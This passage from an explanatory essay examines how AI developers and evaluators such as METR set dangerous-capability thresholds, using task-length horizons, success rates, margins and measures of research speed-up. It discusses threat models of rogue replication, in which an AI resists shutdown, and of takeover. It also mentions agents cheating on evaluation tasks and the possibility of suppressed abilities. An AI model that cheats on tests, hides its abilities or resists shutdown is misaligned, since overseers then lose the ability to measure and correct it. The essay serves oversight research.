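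This reply works for claims about task length. If an agent's horizon rises from four hours to eight, it can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate, whether or not it is twice as capable. But the reply does not show that the gain from four to eight hours equals the gain from eight to 12, or even the gain from two to four. The flat region in METR's data is direct evidence that equal ratios of human time can correspond to unequal gains in success.

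Hours of task length also don't directly measure economic value. Lewis points out that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while the measured effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of roughly 20%, with many caveats. Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, because what people will pay for a better model at least shows what it is worth to them. But extrapolating money is no safer. One commenter on the essay noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would be as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

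## Setting dangerous-capability thresholds in a chosen unit

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's or a government's rules require stronger safeguards. The rules are meant to prevent a harm, such as an AI that keeps itself running on computers nobody controls, so evaluators have to test for the ability before the harm occurs. To make the threshold measurable, someone has to name the harm, choose tasks that stand for it, and state the unit, the success rate and the margin for error. These choices can change when a model crosses the threshold by more than a year.

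### From a harm to a number of hours

METR made all of these choices in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two developments that could lead to AI taking control from people. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was *rogue replication*, in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to run independently and prevents people from shutting it down.

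METR's usual 170 tasks represented both. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes.

The margin had to cover future models too, because a model could be used internally or stolen long before its release. METR therefore estimated how long the horizons of OpenAI's models might become within six months. It resampled its data many times and, in each sample, extended the trend from the model's estimated horizon. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short to pose either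 danger.

A tenfold speed-up in research leaves researchers a tenth of the time they used to need. METR thinks that reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If review takes 20% of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed fivefold, even if the AI writes the code instantly. For a tenfold speed-up, an agent would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, which seems unlikely if it still fails half of all 20-hour tasks. For rogue replication, an agent would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

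METR considered 20 hours safe, but the assessment does not identify the level at which danger begins. A safe level is easier to defend, but a developer can't use it to decide what to do about a model with a horizon of 25 hours.

METR also tested whether disputed scoring decisions could change its conclusion:

| How METR scored the runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven apparently faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
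| Counting runs in which the agent cheated as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min |

METR considered even the last figure far from concerning. But applying the same fivefold margin to it gives about 26 hours, which is over the limit. Few people would count cheating as success, so this doesn't overturn the conclusion, but it shows that the margin matters more than the measured horizon.

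The margin was also smaller than it looked. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative.

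### The units in companies' rules

Anthropic once used task length to define a capability checkpoint. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, set the checkpoint at models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Eight hours is two doublings of two hours, so if the length of tasks models can do doubles every 131 days, they would reach the top of the range nearly nine months after the bottom. The phrase "a wide range" also doesn't specify a success rate.

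OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead defined its "High" level for self-improvement by comparison with a human worker. A model reached that level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. One way to reach the higher "Critical" level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has also defined a threshold by AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

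A threshold written as a job description still has to be measured with tasks. OpenAI used six benchmarks to judge whether GPT-5 had reached High, according to the system card that describes the model's safety tests. One, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 real problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 solved 2%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had improved modestly on all six benchmarks but had not reached High. Outsiders can check such a conclusion only if they know which scores would have counted as High.

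They also need the tests to stay the same. By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-5.4 in March 2026, only two of the six tests remained in the self-improvement section, alongside a new one called Monorepo-Bench. Replacing saturated tests is sensible, but it makes earlier and later results hard to compare unless the developer runs some models on both the old tests and the new ones.

A threshold for hacking could use either the UK AI Security Institute's skill grades or its human completion times, which reach about 12 hours. Skill grades suit the concern that AI could give ordinary criminals the abilities of rare specialists, but a threshold based on grades also needs a success rate. In 2025, a model completed an expert task for the first time, which would cross a threshold of completing at least one expert task but not a threshold of completing half of them.

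A threshold in hours fits the concern that an AI could carry out a long attack alone, but it also has to specify a token budget. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards once a model reached an 80% horizon of eight hours on hacking tasks. By the Institute's measurements, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, well below the threshold, and 14 hours with 50 million, well above it. Attackers choose their own budgets, so the larger budget is the better basis for such a rule.

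### Thresholds on the speed of research

A developer can also measure how fast its research is progressing, without estimating how long a task an AI can do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years of capability improvement at the baseline rate happening in one year.

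Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of it, so a doubling due entirely to more computers or staff would not count. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace. The tenfold speed-up of researchers in METR's assessment would then make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. The "ten" in that assessment is a multiple of researchers' productivity, so it can't be compared directly with the "two" in Anthropic's policy, which is a multiple of the pace of progress.

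On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this claim on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered only Mythos 5.2, while the filing covered the company's research as a whole.

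Task-based measures therefore influenced Anthropic's decision only indirectly, as evidence about the trend. The filing does not state which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

METR's own estimate relied more on tasks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the filing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Part of the evidence was the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index that EconoTimes reported. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

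With an interval that wide, a measurement can't show whether the pace has passed exactly 2. Anthropic's estimates for its July models are an example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

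METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's October assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had since crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

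The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. METR's January 2026 suite gives horizon doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Measured in doublings, the pace since 2024 would be 2.2 times the average since 2019 but only 1.5 times the average since 2023. Anthropic's policy makes the test stricter by also comparing the current pace with the fastest extended progress the company observed before AI contributed much.

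Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are poor evidence. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the small sample and the framing of its staff survey. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Such a trial measures the speed-up directly, and METR considers the method promising as an early warning.

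A speed-up tracks the harm more directly than a time horizon does, because using it doesn't require assuming how long a task an AI must manage before research accelerates. But a speed-up becomes visible only after the faster research has produced new models, and outsiders can't measure it without a company's confidential data. Outsiders can measure a horizon as soon as they have access to the model. A developer worried about automated research should therefore use a horizon as the early trigger and use a speed-up to check it.

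### When would a model cross the threshold?

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards when a model's 50% horizon on software tasks reaches 167 hours, a working month, in the time of contractors new to the code. The best current model has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. The distance between them is

log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06 doublings.

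The crossing date depends on which of METR's trends continues:

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 7.4 months |
| 4.3 months (131 days, models since 2023) | 8.9 months |
| 6.4 months (196 days, models since 2019) | 13.3 months |

Other choices can move the date further. At the fastest pace, a change that multiplies the threshold by a factor *k* delays the crossing by 3.6 × log₂ *k* months:

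| Change | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|
| True horizon 2.3 times as long or as short | 4.3 months earlier or later |
| Threshold in maintainers' time | 8 to 15 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 9 months later |
| 10% success instead of 50% | 14 months earlier |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 19 to 24 months later |

**Human time.** The factor of 2.3 is the possible error from timing people who were consistently faster or slower than intended. This error alone could put the crossing anywhere from 3 to 12 months away.

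If the rule's writers meant a month of work by their own experienced staff, the threshold is higher when measured in contractor hours. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so 167 hours for a maintainer would be about 840 to 3,000 hours for a contractor. However, that ratio comes from very short jobs, and as explained earlier, the gap may be negligible on a month-long job, in which case the date would hardly change.

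**Success rate.** On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and a 10% horizon of about 620 hours. It would therefore have crossed a 167-hour threshold at 10% success nearly seven months ago, but would not cross it at 80% for another 16 months.

The right success rate depends on how much a failure sets back the person or AI causing the harm. An attacker who can try again unnoticed may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, so the evaluator should measure success over several attempts directly. A rogue AI that must avoid detection every day needs a much higher success rate than 10%. A developer that hands its research to agents also needs reliability, because someone has to spend time finding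 and fixing every failure.

**Domain.** In visual computer use, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter, the same model would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour. If the harm requires both kinds of work, the weaker ability determines when an AI could cause it alone. But a person could do the clicking while the AI does the programming, so a misuse threshold should not rely on a weakness that a human accomplice can easily make up for.

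A saturated suite may be unable to show that a model is still below the threshold. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older suite. An evaluator who knows only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours can conclude that it is at most 3.4 doublings from the threshold, or about a year at the fastest pace, and that it may already have crossed it.

METR faced a version of this problem with its 20-hour limit. To estimate the longest horizon its suite could measure, it took the best result any agent achieved on each task and treated these as the results of one imaginary agent. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the apparently faulty tasks, and METR noted that picking the luckiest results made these figures too high. The suite could show that a model with a horizon of under three hours was far from the limit, but METR had not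 shown that the suite could identify a model near 20 hours.

Saturation can also change a decision. With a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, Opus 4.6 would count as safe under a rule based on its best estimate of 12 hours. It would not count as safe if the developer had to show that the model was below the threshold, because its confidence interval extended to 66 hours.

### How early should a threshold trigger?

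A developer can protect against error by acting before the measured horizon reaches the dangerous level. Continue the illustration, and suppose that danger really begins at 167 hours. Assume also that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of 2.3 as one standard deviation, and that nothing else is known about the model's ability. The trigger then depends on how much risk of missing a crossing the developer accepts:

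| Chance that a model at the trigger is already dangerous | Trigger | How early it is at the fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | – |
| 20% | 83 hours | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 42 hours | 7 months |
| 1% | 24 hours | 10 months |

If acting early causes a loss *C* and failing to act on a dangerous model causes a loss *L*, acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. An *L* 20 times as large as *C* would justify the 5% row. For a catastrophe, *L* could be a much larger multiple of *C*, which is the main argument for being conservative. The timing of the evaluation strengthens this argument. METR pointed out in its work on GPT-5 that if it had found serious risks, the best time to reduce them would have passed before it received access to the model, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release.

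False alarms also do harm. Safeguards can delay useful products and take staff away from other safety work, and a company will be tempted to raise a threshold that triggers repeatedly without any sign of danger. But an alarm can be correct even if no danger follows. Anthropic's threshold was meant as an early warning, so ideally models would cross it while the risk is still low. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

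The best compromise is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. At the lowest threshold, the developer could run harder tests, record more of what its agents do and commission an outside review. These steps disrupt so little that many false alarms are acceptable. Pausing training or withholding a model is far more disruptive and should require evidence such as hand-graded projects or a measured speed-up. But if the suite is saturated and better evidence would take months, the developer should not treat the missing evidence as permission to continue.

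Developers should state caution as a separate margin instead of building it into the unit. Suppose a developer uses contractors' time where maintainers' time would fit the harm better, a success rate of 10% where 50% would do, and the upper end of an interval, which is twice the best estimate. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the trigger at least 150 times more cautious, which moves it by more than two years at the fastest pace. Readers of the final number couldn't tell how much of it was caution, and a developer could hide leniency in the same way.

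### Stating a threshold so that others can check it

A threshold that outsiders can check should answer these questions:

1. What is the harm, and does it require an AI working alone or one helping a person?
2. Which tasks stand for the harm, and which abilities that it requires do they leave out?
3. What is the unit? For human time, who are the people, what do they already know about the project, and did someone time them or estimate the times?
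4. What success rate counts, over how many attempts, and does a person or a program judge success?
5. What tools and token budget does the agent get, and would a larger budget still improve the result?
6. Must the best estimate cross the threshold, or is it enough that the confidence interval includes it?
7. How many months of further progress does the margin cover, at what doubling time, and does it allow for models the developer already uses internally?
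8. What is the longest horizon the suite can measure, and what happens when a model exceeds it?
9. For a speed-up, what exactly is speeding up, what is the baseline period, and how will the developer separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and computers?
10. Who makes the decision, which evidence can outsiders see, and what must the developer do by what date after a crossing?

The evaluator should also list what it had to take on trust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the assessment before publication. METR published a summary of the assurances, which let readers see which conclusions would fail if one of the assurances were untrue.
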